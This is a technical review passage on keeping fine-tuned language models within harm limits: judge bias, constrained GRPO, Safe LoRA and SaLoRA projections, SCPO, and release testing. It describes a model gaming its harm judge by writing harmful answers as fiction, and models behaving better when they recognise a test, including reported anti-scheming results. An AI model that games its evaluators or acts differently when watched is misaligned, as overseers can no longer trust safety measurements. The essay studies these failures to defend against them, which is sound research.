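Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with limits of 10% on harmful answers to harmful requests and 10% on refusals of harmless ones. An off-the-shelf model scored the answers. Its average refusal probability was 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. With this 16-point bias, meeting the limit would have required a refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, which pushed the model to refuse less and weakened the limit on harm.

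The remedy was to correct the scores using a stronger judge's labels for answers sampled during training. Over three runs, harm on 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts averaged 8.9% with no limit, 7.6% with the uncorrected judge and 4.8% with the corrected one. The stronger judge also did the final scoring, which might have favoured the corrected version. But labels from a different model gave similar results in a related set-up, with 6.6% harm compared with 6.1%.

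A judge can rank answers well and still be useless for enforcing a limit. Han cubed another scorer's probabilities, which keeps their order but makes them smaller. The constraint then appeared satisfied almost from the start, the multiplier returned to zero, and harm was no lower than without a limit.

The choice of judge can also decide whether a model meets a safety limit. In one run with corrected scores, the harm rate was 7.1% according to a judge given only the text, which is within the 10% limit, but 12.6% according to a judge also given the image. An estimate based on one person's labels for 200 answers was 8.2%. Those labels also suggested that the text-only judge missed 28% of harmful answers.

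These errors existed before training, but training can also teach a model to exploit them. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge catches nine in ten, so the judged rate is 9%. The judge misses every harmful answer written as fiction. If the model learns to write all its harmful answers as fiction, the judged rate falls to zero while the true rate stays at 10%. The likelihood-ratio gradient reinforces this change as much as a real improvement, because both lower the judged rate.

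Correcting the judge with labels on the original model's answers wouldn't prevent this, because that model rarely wrote such answers. The labelled answers have to come from the model as it changes during training. In one run, Han had the stronger judge label every training answer and found that from step 20 of 80 onwards, the corrected estimates stayed within 3 percentage points of the labelled rates. So there was no sign of large-scale exploitation in this short run, though the stronger judge might also have missed some kinds of exploitation.

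### A multiplier that cancels out

Han also had to fix a problem with GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have harm scores p of 0.2 and 0.6, and the penalised reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, which scale to +1 and −1. With λ = 4 the rewards are 0 and −2, which also scale to +1 and −1, so raising the multiplier λ doesn't make training discourage the harmful answer more strongly. In Han's runs with this scaling, λ rose above 3 without lowering harm.

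*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by scaling the reward and the cost separately before applying the multiplier. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated clinical cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 11.8 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO, and both safety measures were also better. Like other Lagrangian methods, this one has no formal guarantee.

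### Projecting low-rank updates

Like SCPO, two earlier methods project weight changes, but they don't measure g during training. Both address a known weakness of fine-tuning, which can make a safe model harmful again even when the new training data are harmless. They work with LoRA, which adds a trainable change ΔW = BA to a frozen weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W.

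*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gets its safety-related directions from two published versions of a model. For each layer, it computes V, the weights of the safety-trained chat model minus those of the base model. After fine-tuning, it multiplies the update ΔW by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This favours the directions in which chat training changed the layer most. The method replaces ΔW with this product only in layers where the two differ strongly.

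This operation rescales what it keeps, so it isn't a true projection. If V has strengths of 0.3 and 0.1 along two directions, ΔW keeps 28% of its component along the first and 3% of its component along the second. Hsu and colleagues also give an exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but for a square matrix V it either doesn't exist or equals the identity, which leaves ΔW unchanged. They report good results with it, so their code presumably computes something else.

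Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 3.03% to 95.76%. Safe LoRA brought that share back to 3.03%. The model's score for general usefulness also returned almost to its original value, so the method may simply have undone most of the fine-tuning. A second test, in which the model was trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the harmful examples, is more convincing. Safe LoRA changed seven layers and cut that share from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summary score fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%, well above the original model's 34%.

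*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) gets its directions from the model's internal activity. Before fine-tuning, it runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and finds the 32 main directions in each layer's outputs. A fixed matrix then removes these directions from everything the LoRA update adds.

Safe LoRA therefore favours changes along the directions in its safety-related subspace, since these resemble earlier safety training, whereas SaLoRA blocks changes along its own so that fine-tuning can't disturb the signals that lead to a refusal.

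Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless dataset raised its harmful-answer rate from 0% to 23.7%. The rate was 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. The test prompts came from the same collection as the 300 used to find the directions, which may favour SaLoRA. On a Mistral model that already gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time, the rate with SaLoRA was still 31.7%. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method related to Safe LoRA, gradually weakens the less safety-related parts of an update instead of removing them.

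Both methods choose their subspace once, whereas SCPO measures g and updates its safe region every round. A fixed subspace takes far less compute because training needs no safety rollouts. But it can't be used to tell whether a particular update was harmful, so someone still has to test the result.

### Could SCPO's projection be used?

Cao and colleagues tested SCPO only on the regression task and the double integrator, so its suitability for language models has to be judged by analysis. The QCQP would not be an obstacle, because its size doesn't depend on the number of weights. Storage is also manageable with LoRA. At two bytes per weight, ten LoRA updates with 16.8 million parameters each take about 340 MB, compared with 140 GB for ten full updates to a 7-billion-parameter model.

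The original model would take the place of the backup controller, so it would already have to meet the safety limit. Llama-2-7B-Chat might meet it, but the Mistral model wouldn't meet any reasonable limit. Requiring the new model to be no more harmful than the original would start training on the constraint boundary, where SCPO can stall.

A smooth and repeatable g is harder to get. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer to a prompt every time, but a tiny weight change can change the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure" and turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The harm rate then changes in jumps, so it has no finite smoothness constant. Random sampling makes the expected harm rate smooth, but it also makes the measurements noisy. At a true rate of 5%, estimates from 1,000 answers have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect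 of one small update.

The number of answers required is another problem. With two evaluations per round and 1,000 answers per evaluation, 80 rounds would take 160,000 answers, over 60 times as many as the 2,560 in one of Han's training runs. Using the projection only once, after ordinary fine-tuning, would take fewer. The bank could hold a few saved versions of the LoRA update and the version that Safe LoRA proposes, which might supply the inward direction that SCPO often lacks. The steps would be long, so the smoothness bound would be unreliable and safety would depend on the final check.

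When individual answers have scores, Constrained GRPO or RL-SGF can estimate a gradient from the same data. SCPO would be more useful if an outside evaluator returned only one score for the whole model.

### Models that recognise a test

Every method that relies on rollouts assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers when it recognises a test and 5% harmful answers otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test prompts, the measured rate is 0.5%. The model passes a 1% limit, although its rate in use could be 5%. A larger test would reduce the random error in the measured rate but would not correct this difference.

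Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence of this problem in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to break rules covertly, and covert actions became much rarer. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested. Experiments showed that awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

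Enforcing a constraint during training could make the problem worse. A model can lower the measured harm rate by becoming safer or by getting better at recognising test prompts, and g doesn't distinguish between the two. Test prompts taken from real use would be harder to recognise, and monitoring after release would show whether the harm rate in real use matches the measured rate.

### Every update or the finished model?

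Users normally see only the released version of a chatbot, while earlier versions answer test prompts on a closed system. A developer can therefore train with an ordinary Lagrangian method and run the strict test only at the end, as HC-RLHF does. Claiming a harm rate below 1% for the final version takes the usual 299 clean answers. Making that claim jointly for 80 updates would take 734 clean answers per update, or nearly 59,000 in total.

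The release test should use a different judge as well as fresh prompts, because training may have adapted the model to the old judge. Ideally, people should also check a sample.

Constraining every update matters when intermediate versions can do harm, such as when a deployed model keeps learning from its users or an agent trains with access to real email accounts. The agent's trial versions must also be safe.
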